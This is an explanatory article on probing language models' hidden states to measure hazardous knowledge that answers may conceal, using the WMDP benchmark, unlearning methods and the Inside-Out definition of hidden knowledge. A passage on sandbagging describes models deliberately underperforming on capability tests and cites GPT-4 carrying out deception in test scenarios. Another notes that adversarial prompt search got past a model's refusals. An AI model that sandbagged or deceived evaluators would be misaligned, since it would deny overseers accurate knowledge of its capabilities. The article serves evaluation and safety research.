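# Probing what language models know in hazardous technical domains

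## Why a model's answers may not show what it knows

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, mostly from the internet, that include material on virology, toxic chemistry and computer intrusion. Governments and AI companies therefore test models for knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They usually do this by asking the model questions and marking its answers.

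A model may fail a question because it lacks the information or because it has the information but does not produce it, and an evaluator who only marks answers cannot tell which. Evaluators with access to the model's internals can also record the numbers it computes on its way to an answer and check whether they encode the correct one. *Represented knowledge* is information about a domain that an evaluator can read from these numbers. *Expressed knowledge* is what the model's output shows, and *hidden knowledge* is the amount by which represented knowledge exceeds expressed knowledge.

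### From text to an answer

An evaluator might give a model this question from school chemistry: "Which gas forms when vinegar reacts with baking soda?" The options are (A) oxygen, (B) hydrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) nitrogen. The prompt (the text the model receives) contains the question and options and ends with "Answer:", and the model has to continue from there.

Modern language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains for non-specialists how they work. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In its example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of often several thousand numbers set during training.

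At this point the vector for "soda" is the same whether the text is about baking or soft drinks. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector for "soda" can reflect the word "baking" before it. The last token's vector can draw on everything before it, including the two ingredients, the word "gas", and the order of the four options.

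The vector for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state* or an activation. Keller and Eisenmann use "hidden state" only for the running memory of an older kind of network, but transformer researchers also use it for these vectors. A 60-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,920 hidden states, and an evaluator who runs the model on their own machine can save all of them.

After the last layer, one more operation converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores are 1.0 for "A", 0.5 for "B", 3.0 for "C" and 0.5 for "D". Counting only these four, softmax gives C about 77 percent and A about 10 percent. The *output margin* between C and A is the difference between their scores,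 2.0. The model uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

A model's reply can differ from the answer option it scores highest. For example, on a question whose correct answer is "C", the model may score "C" above the other three letters but give the highest score in its whole vocabulary to "I", the opening of "I can't help with that". The reply is then a refusal, even though a grader who compared only the scores of the four letters would mark the question as correct.

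### Reading hidden states with a linear probe

A person can't read the answer "carbon dioxide" directly from the four thousand numbers in a hidden state. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from those numbers. For each possible label, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then predicts the label with the highest score. For four-option questions, the labels can be the letters A to D. The evaluator fits the weights on questions with known answers, then tests the probe on questions not used in the fitting. The language model stays unchanged. If the probe picks C for the vinegar question and does similarly well on many other unseen questions, the hidden states contain information about the correct answers that a weighted sum can extract.

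Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, with a separate probe at each layer. They compared the probes to thermometers measuring the temperature at many places at once, and insisted that the measurement must never influence the model.

A probe is itself trained, and after a few hundred chemistry questions it might have learned some chemistry, or a habit of the question writers, such as making the correct option the longest. A good score therefore means little without a *control*, a comparison that shows how well the probe would do if the model lacked the knowledge in question.

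### The WMDP benchmark

Most work on hazardous domains uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Because more than half of the questions are on cybersecurity, an average over all three fields is a poor guide to what a model knows about biology or chemistry.

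When Li and colleagues wrote, the evaluations that governments and AI companies used were private and covered a few specific scenarios, which left outside researchers with little to work on. But a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. WMDP therefore asks about knowledge close to the hazard, which is why its name includes the word "proxy". A question may concern a precursor (research that someone would need to understand before attempting the dangerous step), a topic closely related to the sensitive one, or one component of a larger whole. The questions go beyond the textbook facts that every biology student needs but stop short of anything resembling instructions.

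Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question gave away sensitive information, and Li and colleagues withheld those that did. They also had the set assessed against United States export controls.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps. This second claim is easy to accept, but the first depends on the model's answers being a fair sample of what it knows, and they can fail to be one for several reasons.

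### Why an answer can fall short

**Refusal.** After training a model on raw text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give responses that human raters prefer. Part of this later training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and Li and colleagues describe it as the primary safeguard against misuse. There is little reason to expect it to erase what the model knows. Li and colleagues tested Yi-34B, an openly available model, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The model refused both, but an automated search for adversarial prompts obtained the answers in fewer than 50 steps. When a model refuses a question, its hidden states should therefore carry the correct answer about as well as they would in the same model without refusal training.

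In some systems, the refusal happens outside the model's weights. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a filter that compares each query with a list of plain-language rules about forbidden topics. With Qwen3-14B, the filter refused 94 to 96 percent of the questions in each of the three WMDP fields and about 3 percent of those in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Pan and Wang call this a form of unlearning, but the filter doesn't change the underlying model, so the model's hidden states for any given prompt stay the same.

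In the stricter sense, *unlearning* is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model while keeping the rest. Li and colleagues published one such method with their benchmark. On hazardous text, it pushes the model's hidden states toward one fixed random vector, which leaves later layers with little usable information. On ordinary text, it penalises any departure from the original hidden states. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, this cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1.

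An accuracy of 31.2 percent could mean that the training removed the knowledge or that it only broke the link between the knowledge and the output. A probe on the hidden states should still find the answers at some layer if only the link is broken, but should do no better than it would on a model that never learned the material if the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues found that their probes scored only slightly above chance, which they take as a sign that the change is more than superficial. But they concede that a method which alters just three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Pan and Wang go further and say that weight-changing methods often suppress a behaviour and leave the underlying knowledge open to relearning.

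The alternative, *data filtering*, avoids this doubt, at least in principle. The developer leaves the chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. If the filtering succeeds, a low score does not understate what the model knows, and the hidden states should carry only what a model could work out from related material that stayed in. However, as Li and colleagues note, someone who can train the model further may put the missing information back.

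**The prompt or answer format may be poor.** Language models are sensitive to wording and layout, so Li and colleagues ran their tests through a standard software package to keep the prompts uniform. They took the highest-scoring of the four letters as the model's answer. A model could fail the vinegar question in that format and still write "the fizzing is carbon dioxide" when asked in ordinary prose, because it knows the chemistry but has trouble matching it to a letter. Its hidden states would then probably hold the substance of the answer, though perhaps in a form that a probe for letters would miss. A very confusing prompt may also spoil the hidden states, since the model computes them from the prompt. Better *elicitation* (any method for getting a model to show the most it can do) should close much of the gap between what the model knows and what it answers, without a probe.

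**Failure to recall.** A model's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, which stay the same across prompts, but the model computes new hidden states for each prompt. If a prompt doesn't trigger a fact stored in the weights, the hidden states won't contain it, and both the answer and a probe will miss it. A fact may also appear in the middle layers and fade before the last one, in which case a probe of the middle layers would find it. A probe that finds nothing is therefore evidence about the hidden states for the prompts tested, but weaker evidence about what the weights contain.

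**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test of its abilities. Keller and Eisenmann cite work from 2024 in which GPT-4 carried out deception strategies in test scenarios. This is evidence that a model can deceive, but it does not establish that any model uses this ability to fail tests. The effect of sandbagging on hidden states depends on how the model does it. A model that avoids the correct option on purpose has to identify it first, so the hidden states should carry the answer, and if the model did this consistently, it would score well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that picks letters at random does not need to work out the answer, so a probe might find very little.

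Refusal, sandbagging by avoidance, and unlearning that only masks knowledge should all leave a correct answer in the hidden states and a poor one in the output. A successful probe can therefore show that the model knows more than its output suggests, but finding the cause requires other evidence, starting with how the developer trained the model.

### Who wants the measurement

A developer deciding whether to release a model, and with what protections, wants to know what hazardous knowledge the model has. *Exploration Hacking* describes WMDP, a test of such knowledge, as a standard benchmark among developers. A low score is less reassuring than it looks if the model still has the knowledge and is refusing to share it, because the safety of the release then depends on those refusals holding up against people who try to get around them. This matters even more when the developer plans to publish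 the weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away.

Public institutes face the same question when they test safeguards. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-made tests, includes the *WMDP* benchmark under the label "Safeguards". An institute that audits a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge has to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, but it often lacks the access it needs. An ordinary commercial interface gives outsiders the model's text and at most some of its output scores. Probing requires the hidden states, so outsiders can probe a closed model only if the developer cooperates.

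Researchers who design unlearning methods have to decide which method to trust. They aim for lower accuracy on WMDP with little loss elsewhere, but a filter in front of an unchanged model can produce the same result. By measuring the model's hidden states, they can distinguish such a filter from a method that changes what the model represents.

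## Defining knowledge so that answers and hidden states can be compared

To show that a model's hidden states contain more knowledge than its answers do, an evaluator needs a definition of knowledge that applies to both. Suppose a probe gets 70 percent of a set of chemistry questions right and the model gets 50 percent. If the probe only had to choose between two candidate answers while the model had to write its own, the 20-point gap could come entirely from the probe having an easier task.

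Marking a model's answer to a question is a poor way to define what it knows, even if we consider only its output. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a common convention under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The paper points out that a model that completes this sentence with "Berlin" may complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg".

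*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) identifies two more problems. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so an early token can lead it to a wrong answer even when it assigns a higher overall probability to a correct one. A single correct answer also doesn't establish full knowledge, since a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City".

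### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues look at how the model scores many candidate answers. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). For each fact, they consider every phrasing of the question and every plausible answer, meaning any wording of any entity of the right type, which for a capital is any city. They then pair each correct answer with each wrong one.

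A scoring function is any procedure that uses the model to assign a number to a candidate answer. For one phrasing of the question, K is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. Averaging over all phrasings gives K for the fact. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. The stricter measure K* is 1 if the function orders every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

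An *external* scoring function can use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an *internal* one can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function beats every external function by a margin Δ:

average K (internal) > highest average K (any external) + Δ

Gekhman and colleagues set the margin with a significance test, so a gap counts only if chance would rarely produce it. They also require that the scoring function be fitted without the tested fact, because otherwise a probe could itself supply the knowledge.

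The definition is easy to apply to multiple-choice tests such as WMDP. A question with one correct and three wrong options has three pairs, so K can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. K* is 1 exactly when the correct option scores highest, so average K* equals ordinary accuracy. If we use the model's scores for the four letters, a pair is in the right order when the output margin between the correct letter and the wrong one is positive. Guessing gives an average K of 0.5 but an average K* of 0.25, so a probe's K and a model's accuracy are not directly comparable.

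K resembles AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. But researchers usually calculate AUC over a whole dataset, while K compares only answers to the same question. Suppose a probe gives high scores to every candidate on easy questions and low scores to every candidate on hard ones. If the easy questions have more correct candidates, the probe's AUC over the dataset will exceed 0.5 even if it can't order the answers to any single question and its K is therefore no better than guessing.

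### A worked example

One of the test questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, and the reference answer is Volvo Buses. The question is harder than it looks because BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to score six candidate answers in four ways.

The *answer probability* is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the answer in turn. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so the *length-normalised probability* is its *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. The *true-or-false judgement* is the probability that the model replies "correct" when the prompt shows it the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. These three scores are external. The fourth comes from a linear probe that estimates from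 a hidden state whether the answer is correct.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | True-or-false | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
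| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" scores above three wrong answers but below "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so K is 3/8. Length normalisation lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces K to 2/8. In the true-or-false judgement, "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores above two. K is 5/8 because a tie does not count as a success. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8.

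However, all of the probe's scores are below 0.5, so an evaluator who used it to classify answers one at a time, with 0.5 as the cutoff, would reject all six, including the correct ones. K measures only whether the scores rank the answers to a question correctly, and a probe can rank answers well without giving sensible probabilities.

The result also depends on which candidate answers are ranked. If the only two candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have ranked them correctly and the example would have shown no hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took most of their candidates from the model's own answers, which tend to include tempting mistakes such as "BMW". Most randomly chosen companies would have been too easy to reject.

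### How much knowledge was hidden

The full study used about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, a public collection based on Wikidata. The questions covered four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with a single clear answer that is hard to guess. A model could guess a capital city from about 200 possibilities, but it has little chance of guessing a spouse.

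The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model and used a different language model to grade them. For 64 percent of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it to the candidates by hand.

The probe gave a higher average K than any of the three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The gap was 40 percent on average, 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. These are relative differences, so an increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent.

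The true-or-false judgement was the best external score in every combination. Llama's small gap would have been considerably larger without it, because Llama could often recognise a correct answer that it was unlikely to write. Adding an external score can only shrink the measured gap and improving the probe can only widen it, so any figure for hidden knowledge depends on the methods the evaluator tried. In this study, only the probe had the benefit of training on labelled answers.

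Most surprisingly, in 9 percent of questions the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 percent when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent. A probe that had only learned to favour answers the model is likely to write would have ranked these answers near the bottom, so the result is good evidence that the probe detects something else. However, the result relies on K*, which a single wrongly marked candidate can change from 0 to 1.

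Someone who can only read the model's replies has almost no access to such knowledge. The model's ordinary answers were correct 21.2 percent of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples, the probe chose correctly 32.0 percent of the time. To reach that accuracy, a user would need access to the hidden states and a list of candidates that already included the correct answer.

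The definition averages over many phrasings of a question, but the study used only one because sampling and marking so many answers takes a lot of resources. A different wording might have led a model to state some of the facts that appeared to be hidden.

### Stored, readable, usable and stated

Gekhman and colleagues describe hidden knowledge as something a model has in its parameters, but a probe reads hidden states, which also depend on the prompt. Information is *stored* if the weights contain it, *readable* if a probe can extract it from the hidden states for some prompt, *usable* if the model's later computation can draw on it, and *stated* if it appears in the output.

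Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can store a fact without being able to answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Since the researchers controlled all the training data, they knew the models had read each tested fact but had never seen a question about it.

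When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, it could recite the texts almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of the six facts correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the test group correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33 percent, because the date always came directly after the name. Using a model more than five times as large didn't solve the problem, and neither did making 1,350 passes over the biographies. But when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

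Their probes suggest this is because the models trained on one biography per person had learned to predict the employer from the whole preceding text (this birth date, this university, therefore this company) without connecting it to the person. In these models, a probe placed after the name, before any of the six facts had appeared, identified the employer about 2 percent of the time, close to guessing. Accuracy stayed low until the token just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100 percent. After training on five varied biographies per person, the probe identified the employer almost perfectly straight after the name.

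An evaluator who probed the first model only at people's names would therefore have wrongly concluded that it had never learned where they worked. Evaluators often train a model further on questions to elicit what it knows, but this would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

Some specialised hazardous material may appear in only one or two training documents, and a model might be able to recite such a document without being able to answer questions about it. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people improved a model's answers about others who had only one. A model trained on varied texts about ordinary biology may therefore be able to answer questions about a rare fact that appeared in only one form. The experiments used small models and artificial text, so they show that these effects can occur but not how common they are in commercial models.

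*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied rare facts in a more realistic setting, using entities that appeared exactly once in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is fully public. It reports that the hidden states separated these rare facts with a score of 84 percent, while the models' answers reached only 54 percent. The difference narrowed as the models got larger. This 30-point difference does not measure hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it, because it compares a probe's score with a score for the models' answers.

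Testing whether a model can use readable information takes a different kind of experiment. A probe shows that some weighted sum of a hidden state gives the right label, but the model may never compute anything like that sum. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a test from Marks and Tegmark. The experimenters find a pattern in the hidden states that appears to separate true statements from false ones. They then ask the model whether Paris is in France and change the pattern from "true" to "false" while the model processes the question. If such changes reliably make the model's answers worse, the model was using the pattern. *Inside-Out* compares scores without changing the hidden states, so it shows that the information was readable but not whether the model could use it.

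What a model states depends heavily on how someone asks. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Inside-Out*, uses this variation to estimate what models have stored without looking at hidden states. The study uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can usually supply the fact when given the original text up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. It *knows* the fact if it usually answers all four standalone questions about it correctly. Two questions ask about the fact in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (who played their first gig there?).

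GPT-5 and Gemini-3, leading models of 2025, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without intermediate reasoning. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that looks hidden. This is a plausible explanation for part of the gap in *Inside-Out*, which phrased each question only one way.

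Their two tests also suit different purposes. A user who wants dependable answers needs the model to pass on every phrasing. An evaluator concerned about misuse should give more weight to the looser test, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. K falls between the two because it averages over phrasings, so a model with a moderate K may still rank the answers perfectly on one phrasing.

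The models had more trouble writing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but the gap disappeared when they could choose from a list. WMDP questions are also multiple choice, so a high score shows that a model can recognise the correct answers but may overstate what it could produce unaided.

### What philosophers would require

Philosophers generally require more for knowledge than a correct ranking. Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions into conditions that a language model could meet or fail. The most demanding, from Crispin Sartwell, requires a model to be confident in a true statement and everything that follows from it, and not in anything that contradicts it. Robert Nozick's definition requires a true belief with a justification. For J. L. Austin, knowledge is belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters. Linda Zagzebski requires that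 the belief result from aiming at the truth, and Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as a basic state that other concepts cannot explain.

In a small test, whether Llama-3-8B knew that platypuses are mammals depended on the definition of knowledge. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by Sartwell's standard the model doesn't know that they are. Fierro and colleagues judge that it does know by Nozick's standard, because it could explain the classification step by step, and by Austin's, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is usually a safe prediction. K for this fact would be 1 if the model scored "mammal" above "bird", "reptile" and the other candidates.

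Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores related facts. A model with a high K, like one with a high WMDP score, may therefore still be unable to combine the separate facts.

In 2024, Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54 percent said that language models do not know things today, and 11 percent said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent yes. Some respondents may have changed their minds after seeing later models, but the two groups also disagreed about definitions of knowledge, which better models would not settle. About half of the philosophers rejected the idea that a true belief is enough for knowledge, while about half of the computer scientists accepted it.

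Herrmann and Levinstein ask when a pattern in a model's hidden states counts as a belief. They propose four criteria, which a pattern can meet to varying degrees. The pattern should be *accurate* on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It should be *coherent*, giving matching results for rephrased statements and opposite results for a statement and its negation. It should be *uniform*, meaning the same method can read it across subjects. Finally, the model should *use* it in producing its output, which is what interventions test.

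Herrmann and Levinstein developed these criteria partly because accuracy alone had proved misleading. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. Their data contained no negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added some in earlier work, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up some property that coincided with truth in the original data. It could have been one of many, such as being both true and easy to check online.

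*Inside-Out* provides good evidence of accuracy but little evidence on the other standards. It partly avoids the problem with Azaria and Mitchell's probes because it compares answers to the same question, so a property that all the answers share cannot affect their ranking. But it does not test negations or alternative phrasings. Its single probe worked on four relations, but this only weakly supports uniformity because the training data included all four.

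Uniformity will often matter most to evaluators of hazardous knowledge, because they may have to train a probe on harmless questions and apply it to dangerous ones. Herrmann and Levinstein note some evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings. If a pattern can shift within one simple topic, evaluators can't assume that a probe trained on textbook biology will work on specialised virology, and should at least test it on a subject absent from its training.

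## Building a knowledge probe step by step

Fitting a linear probe takes seconds once the hidden states are saved. Before fitting it, an evaluator has to decide what to label, which token and layer to read, which classifier to fit, and which questions to hold out for testing. Each decision affects what a good score means.

### What to label

For the question about vinegar and baking soda, the evaluator could run the model once with all four options and label the hidden state "C". They could instead run it on the question four times, once with each candidate answer, and label each run "correct" or "incorrect". Or they could write statements such as "Vinegar and baking soda produce carbon dioxide" and label them true or false.

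Li and colleagues trained a four-way probe to predict the letter of the correct answer, using half of the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, and tested it on the other half. This method needs only one run of the model per question, and random guessing scores 25 percent for both the probe and the model. But the probe misses knowledge that the model has failed to match to a letter.

Gekhman and colleagues labelled pairs of a question and a candidate answer. A probe trained on these pairs scores each candidate separately, so the evaluator can rank any number of them and calculate K. Models often assign low probability to invented wrong answers, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect improbable text. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took wrong answers from the model's own samples. Ye and colleagues did the same in their study of rare facts, but used one of the remaining options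 when the model produced no wrong answer.

True-or-false statements are easy to write in bulk. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained its probes on 5,000 of them. To use such statements with WMDP, however, an evaluator would have to rewrite every question as several statements. Gekhman and colleagues warn that the statements must follow a fixed template and differ only in the fact they state, or the wording could affect the scores.

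Pairs are probably the best default for WMDP, because they keep the experts' wording and allow ranking. The four pairs from one question share most of their text, so they must all go into the training set or all into the test set.

### Which token and layer to read

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) probes the last token's hidden state, as do most similar studies, because only that state can draw on the whole input. A probe on an earlier token could not distinguish the candidate "New York City" from "New York Times", for example.

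*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that probing the last token assumes the model carries the relevant information to the end. In "Boston is in the US.", a last-token probe reads the full stop, although the claim is complete before it. The paper recommends letting the method search for the best position, since it isn't known in advance.

The evidence on which token position to probe is mixed. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the publication dates of news headlines. The probes did notably better on a full stop added after the headline than on the headline's last word, which suggests that the model gathers a summary of the sentence there. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the last token, all tokens and an average over tokens, and chose the average. In the experiments with invented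 biographies, a probe at the person's name missed an employer that the model could recite. An evaluator who finds nothing at one position should therefore try others before concluding that the knowledge is absent.

For a letter probe, the natural position is the last token before the model answers. The model computes its answer from that token's final hidden state, so the probe may mostly pick up the letter the model is about to choose. It would then add little information beyond the output scores.

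The text around the question affects the probe's score too. Gurnee and Tegmark also predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score by a surprising amount.

Probes usually work best on the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found this across all its models and datasets, while Gurnee and Tegmark saw scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off. Early layers have combined little information from different tokens, and the last layers probably specialise in predicting the next token. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the best layer was the same in a base model (one trained only to predict text) and in the chat model built from it.

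### The classifier

For labels with two values, the standard choice is *logistic regression*. It turns a hidden state h into a probability that the candidate is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of the probe's weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

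where y is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for an incorrect one, and the sum runs over the training examples. The first part grows when the probe gives a low probability to the true label. The second part is λ times the sum of the squared weights, a penalty that discourages large weights. Adding such a penalty is called *regularisation*. A four-letter probe uses softmax to turn its four scores into probabilities.

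*Ridge regression* predicts a number instead of a probability. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus the same penalty, and the best weights have an exact formula:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Each row of A is the hidden state for one training example, y lists the values to predict, and I is the identity matrix. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression to predict coordinates and dates. An evaluator can also use it as a classifier by coding correct answers as 1 and incorrect ones as −1.

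An even simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the false examples from the average of the true ones and uses the difference as w. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that this worked reasonably well, but that logistic regression and another linear classifier, the support vector machine, were the most accurate. Small neural networks did worse. Gurnee and Tegmark also gained little from using a neural network instead of a linear probe. With Llama-2-70B, a linear probe explained 91.1 percent of the variation in the locations of places around the world, and a network with 256 hidden units explained 92.6 percent. For places in New York City, the linear probe explained 35.9 percent and the network 31.2 percent.

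Besides accuracy, another reason to prefer a linear probe is that a more flexible classifier can more easily work out the answers itself from information in the hidden states. The evaluator would then credit the model with the classifier's work. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) say in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that using a linear probe makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

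The drawback of a linear probe is that it can miss information the hidden states contain, so a low score doesn't show that the information is absent. Suppose one number in the hidden state is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, except that the signs reverse when the statement contains a "not". A second number records whether there is a "not". Together the two numbers determine whether the statement is true, but combining them requires multiplication, which a weighted sum can't do. A linear probe trained on an even mixture of true and false statements, with and without "not", would do no better than guessing.

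### Why a perfect training score means nothing

Many models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Suppose an evaluator has 204 training questions, with one candidate answer for each, and wants the probe to give exactly 1 for correct candidates and −1 for incorrect ones. The evaluator must then solve 204 equations with 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the constant). Unless some hidden states are combinations of others, a solution exists for every set of labels. Even if the evaluator assigned the labels by tossing a coin, an unpenalised probe would fit all 204, but it would do no better than guessing on new questions.

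Using all four candidates per question gives 816 examples, still far too few to prevent a linear classifier from perfectly separating randomly labelled examples. Even with about 8,200 examples, twice the number of unknowns, it can typically do so for half of all random labellings.

The penalty λ limits this problem. A large λ forces the probe to rely on patterns that many examples share, but too large a value also suppresses useful patterns. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the probe on all but one of the training examples, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for every example. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried 20 values from 0.01 to 1,000 with this method, and 29 values up to 100,000 for some analyses. Gurnee and Tegmark also reduced the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by keeping only the directions along which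 the hidden states varied most.

More labelled questions help too. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions and found that 1,000 worked almost as well, so 2,000 was probably enough. An evaluator with 204 questions can't assume that is enough, and should plot the probe's score against training set size to see whether it is still rising.

### Choosing the layer without looking at the test questions

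Researchers usually fit a separate probe for every layer and report the best one. If they choose it using the test questions, the reported score will be too high on average.

Suppose the hidden states contain nothing useful, so every layer's probe has a true accuracy of 25 percent. With 204 test questions, chance typically shifts each measured accuracy by about 3 points. If the errors at 32 layers were independent, the highest measured accuracy would average about 31 percent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real bias is smaller, but choosing the best layer still overstates the probe's accuracy.

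Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer's score on a held-out evaluation set. If they also used that set to choose the layer, their figures are slightly too high. Li and colleagues report scores for every layer, but the highest of those scores has the same bias. For a 32-layer model tested on half of the biology questions, the bias could reach about 3.5 points. Li and colleagues found that probes on unlearned models scored slightly above chance, and part of that excess may be luck.

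The remedy is to choose the layer without using the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues set aside about 200 questions for this, separate from both the training and the test questions. When questions are scarce, the evaluator can instead divide the training set into five parts, or *folds*. For each combination of layer and λ, the evaluator fits the probe on four folds and scores it on the fifth, repeating until each fold has been used for scoring once. The evaluator then picks the combination with the best average score, refits the probe with it on the whole training set, and runs that probe on the test questions once.

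The same rule covers every other choice, including the token position, the wording of the prompt and even standardisation, which rescales each number in the hidden state to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *World Properties without World Models* calculated these averages on the training folds alone, so that the test examples could not influence the probe.

### Training on questions the model can answer

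If the labelled pairs come from marking the model's own answers, most of the correct answers will be to questions the model can answer reliably, and most of the wrong ones to questions it can't. The probe can then score well by detecting whether a question is familiar to the model, even if it gives "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide" equally high scores on the vinegar question.

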